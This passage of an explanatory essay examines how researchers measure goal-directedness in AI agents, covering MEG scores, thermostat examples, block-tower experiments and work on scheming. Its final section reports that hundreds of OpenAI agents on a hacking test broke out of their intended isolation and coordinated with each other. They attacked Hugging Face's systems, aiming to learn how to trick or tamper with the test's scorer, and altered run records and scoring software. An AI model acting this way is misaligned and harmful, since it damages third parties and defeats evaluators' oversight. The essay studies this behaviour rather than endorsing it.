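where U(d, s) is how well the option serves the goal, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. Of all the ways of behaving that serve the goal equally well on average, the formula gives the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The score is then

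> MEG = the maximum over β of E[log P(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where *n* is the number of options and E is the average over the choices that the system actually makes. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

Suppose the agent works on many projects. In each one the file is in either folder A or folder B, the documentation correctly names the folder, and the agent can open only one. Opening the right folder has a value of 1 and opening the wrong one 0. If the agent opens the right folder nine times in ten, the best β is about 2.2, which predicts the right folder with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

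> 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

An agent that opened folders at random would score 0, and one that was always right would score 1. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give a score of 0.37 to an agent that was right nine times in ten. In their example, a mouse that heads for the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

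An agent that opened the *wrong* folder nine times in ten would also score 0.53 bits. Like a student who gets nearly every true-or-false question wrong, it evidently isn't guessing. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a system a negative score instead.

The score is lower for goals that are easy to achieve by accident. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. Widening the goal from one square to four lowered the score for the best possible behaviour from 37.8 to 18.9. Similarly, if Ruth said only that the agent "wanted to do something with files", her claim would be safe but have very little evidence behind it, since almost any commands would fit.

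A system can also get the maximum score trivially, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed at the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. The goal has to concern something beyond the system's own actions, such as the result of the test.

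Ruth and Owen can't use MEG to settle their disagreement about the high score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate event, it will appear at least as directed at the event as at the outcome. If the score depends only on the test, the agent can't look more directed at the score than at the test, even if the score is its only goal. Ruth and Owen would need the other method, which is to break the connection between the test and the score.

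The score also applies only to the situations in which someone measured it. If the documentation always named folder A, an agent looking for the file and a routine that always opened A would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's situation might distinguish "true" goals from spurious ones, which happen to predict its behaviour in one setting but not in another. Owen has little reason to object to "true" here, because they explain what the word rules out.

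### What the two measures say of a thermostat

McCarthy was willing to credit a thermostat with the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature. Kenton and colleagues test this idea by imagining that the heater is rewired to cool the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so by their definition the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

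MEG gives a very different result. If the goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees and the options are "on" and "off", a thermostat that never makes a mistake scores 1 bit per decision, more than the agent scored for finding the right folder nine times in ten. At one decision a minute, that adds up to 1,440 bits a day. A high total doesn't show that a system wants something strongly, because the total depends on how many decisions the system makes and how many options it has. For the same reason, the total is a poor way to compare systems that do different jobs.

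Whether the thermostat's high score is a defect depends on what we take the score to mean. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as evidence against a purely random policy, which is a weak comparison because nobody thinks that a thermostat switches at random. Interpretationists such as Dennett compare a mental explanation with the best non-mental one, and we could adapt MEG to do the same. If we subtracted the score of the best simple rule, such as "on below 20 degrees, off above", instead of the score for random choice, the thermostat's 1 bit would become 0. The settings-file agent should keep more of its score if its tasks vary enough. Ruth and Owen would first have to agree on which rules count as simple.

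The verdict that a thermostat isn't an agent has a weakness too, because it depends on which variables we choose. If we treat the hours of heating per day as the thermostat's action and install a weaker heater, the thermostat does adapt, by running the heater longer. Kenton and colleagues accept that how coarsely we describe a system may affect whether we find an agent in it. Their example of the rewired heater is still useful, because it shows something about the thermostat that a person who credited it with a goal would probably get wrong.

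### Ability and effort

An agent that opens the wrong folder may not be trying to find the file, or it may be trying and have misread the documentation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by measuring a model's skills first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

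> (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged what the model could do.

Their tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, which the models measured and stacked by typing commands. Each measurement had a random error of around a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The experimenters separately had each model estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights equally well while building.

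In an invented example with five blocks, a tower of two blocks chosen at random averages 15 centimetres. Based on a model's skill at estimating heights, its towers should average 17.3 centimetres, but they actually average 16.6. The model therefore gains 1.6 centimetres over the random average instead of the predicted 2.3, so its goal-directedness is 1.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.7.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The researchers found that the greater length of the larger tasks didn't explain the decline.

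Models could also be highly goal-directed without fully succeeding. Another task required them to plan two towers of similar height and then build them, while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they built as well here as when building was their only task. GPT-4o had lower goal-directedness because it was almost perfect when it only had to build, but no better than the others at the whole task.

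Models ranked roughly the same on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this ranking also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the measure meets the fourth requirement, since a score on one task predicts something about behaviour on another.

A low score is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained their models to keep outputs short and finish quickly. If a model stops measuring early, Owen might say that it didn't really want a tall tower, but it could be pursuing another goal quite efficiently. When the experimenters told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but its results remained well below what its abilities predicted. It did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

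A thermostat would presumably score 1 on this measure, because it has no ability that it fails to use. So we can't use the score to judge whether a system is sophisticated enough to have goals. It is more useful to someone who already accepts that a model is working towards a goal and wants to know how far to rely on it. Today's agents may score quite differently from those of early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models of the time because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

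### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

The goal of building a tall tower came from the instructions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether models also have preferences of their own. It elicits preferences from models and uses them to assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that a model tends to choose the outcome with the higher utility. It concludes that models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases from their training.

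Such numbers exist only if the preferences are consistent. If a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, no set of numbers will fit. A model that answered at random would give circular preferences like these for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. If a model's preferences are circular far less often than that, something other than chance must explain it.

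Consistent choices can have an explanation other than a value, though. A system that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will consistently prefer coffee to milk and milk to tea, and a set of utilities will fit its choices perfectly. But if someone writes "chai" instead of "tea", tea will become its first choice. To rule out explanations like this, an experimenter would have to reword the options, reorder them and ask about them in the middle of unrelated work.

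Even a preference that survived all this might only be a consistent way of answering questions. A coding agent can say that it prefers short solutions, for instance, without ever shortening one. *Utility Engineering* also looks for representations of utility inside the models. If changing such a representation changed both which solution the agent wrote and which one it said it preferred, the preference would be much harder to dismiss as a verbal habit.

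### A warning from research on apes

Some researchers study whether AI systems *scheme*, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. They recommend that people who study scheming avoid the same mistakes.

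An anecdote can mislead. Suppose a chimpanzee who knows the signs for "water" and "bird" makes one after the other as a swan swims past. Her trainer may report that she has invented a name for swans, but she could also have been naming the water and the bird separately. The story also leaves out the times she combined unrelated signs, such as "water shoe". To choose between these explanations, we would need a record of everything she signed, and some idea in advance of what she would do if she had invented the name.

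The same applies to a startling transcript picked out of thousands. It also applies to Ruth, because the log of one run in which an agent looked in folder A is an anecdote too. Nearly all her arguments with Owen have ended with a proposal for more runs.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) partly answers the criticism. The experimenters first gave their agent standard tests of ability, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of skill for the lack of a goal. They then made controlled changes to its environment. Its behaviour remained reliable when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to achieve one goal as a step towards another. It was less reliable when the task became harder or the environment contained irrelevant things that resembled goals. Finally, they used probes to test whether they could read information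 relevant to the goal from the agent's activations before and after it reasoned.

Irrelevant cues are an especially good control. We could add an empty folder called "settings" to a project whose documentation names folder C. If the agent opens "settings" first, the folder's name probably explains its choice better than a search guided by the documentation does. A researcher who had only seen the agent succeed in ordinary projects could not know this.

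This study shows that researchers can investigate an agent's goals without relying on anecdotes, but it concerns goals that the experimenters set openly. Covert goals are harder to investigate because the researcher doesn't know the goal beforehand, and an agent hiding one would try to behave normally during the test.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which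 evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of these took part in the attack. For each task, an agent had to break into a piece of test software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Because the test was flawed, many agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way.

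Within hours of making contact, and well before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, so if they had wanted only flags, they would have had no reason to go to Hugging Face. But they also believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained its flag as intended. An agent that believed this needed to know how the scorer would judge the record, and other agents' runs might help it find out.

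This evidence doesn't entirely rule out theft, because "the answer" to one of these tasks could mean the flag or a legitimate way of getting it. An agent that already had the flag might still have wanted to copy someone else's legitimate method. Wijk and colleagues reply that many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, in which case there was no such method to steal. This is convincing for those agents, but less so for any that thought their task could be done.

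The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have succeeded by submitting the flags they had. As with folder A, we can make sense of what they did only by supposing that they acted on a false claim they had read, here in the paper describing the test. Again we have to infer the belief and the goal together, since someone who overlooked the false belief might well conclude that the agents were after the flags.

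The investigators could also read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials. This reasoning is better evidence than answers in a later interview, because the agents wrote it before they acted and it fits what they then did. But they had all been reading the same messages. If an early message said that the group needed to learn about the scorer, hundreds of later agents may have just repeated that reason, so we shouldn't treat each agent's statement as independent evidence.

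Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. We would expect this if the agents were looking for information about the scorer, but it is weak evidence that they were, because activity would have fallen whatever they wanted. Wijk and colleagues note that many runs, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, ended at about the same time.

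Owen may doubt that we need to talk about motives at all. He could suggest the simpler rule that agents do whatever most of the messages they read are about. This rule predicts very well who joined, since over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Asking about motives adds very little if we only want to predict whether the next agent to arrive will join in.

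The rule "they copied one another" does worse at predicting what the messages would be about, because it doesn't suggest any particular subject. For more than a day before the attack, most of the agents' joint effort had gone into making an improperly obtained flag look acceptable, by altering the software they were supposed to break into, the records of their runs or the scoring itself. Some agents even ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, though many of these agents may have thought they would be disqualified anyway. The goal of getting past the scorer connects this work with the attack and suggests what the agents would look for once they were inside.

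Owen could keep these predictions without using the word "motive". He could say that the agents were in state G0034, which leads a system to seek information about the scorer by whatever means it has, and which ends when that information no longer affects whether the system passes. His description would predict exactly as much as Wijk and colleagues' does, because it makes the same claim about what the agents would do in different circumstances. If he also dropped that claim and kept only a list of the messages and commands, he would have an accurate history of the attack but could not say what would have happened if the scorer had been different.

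An experiment could better distinguish the explanations. One group of new agents, in a sealed copy of the test, could choose between a description of the scorer and a set of worked solutions. Another group could learn, from a source they trusted, that the scorer checked only the flag. If Wijk and colleagues are right, most of the first group should choose the description, and the second group should submit their flags and lose interest in the scorer. If Owen's rule is right, agents in either group should keep doing whatever the others were doing. The original agents can't take part, because OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind most of the activity and closed it to research.

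Everything we know about these motives comes from one test over one week, and mostly from one unreleased model. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model named in the investigation, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data didn't include all the messages. This evidence is too limited to establish how often agents try to deceive a scorer, or whether a different model would have had the same motive.

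The investigation also lacked a comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that used the message board. Some of the others may have had possible tasks and no reason to cheat, while others may never have found the board. Among agents that found it, comparing those with possible tasks to those with impossible ones would show how much the prospect of failing affected their interest in the scorer.
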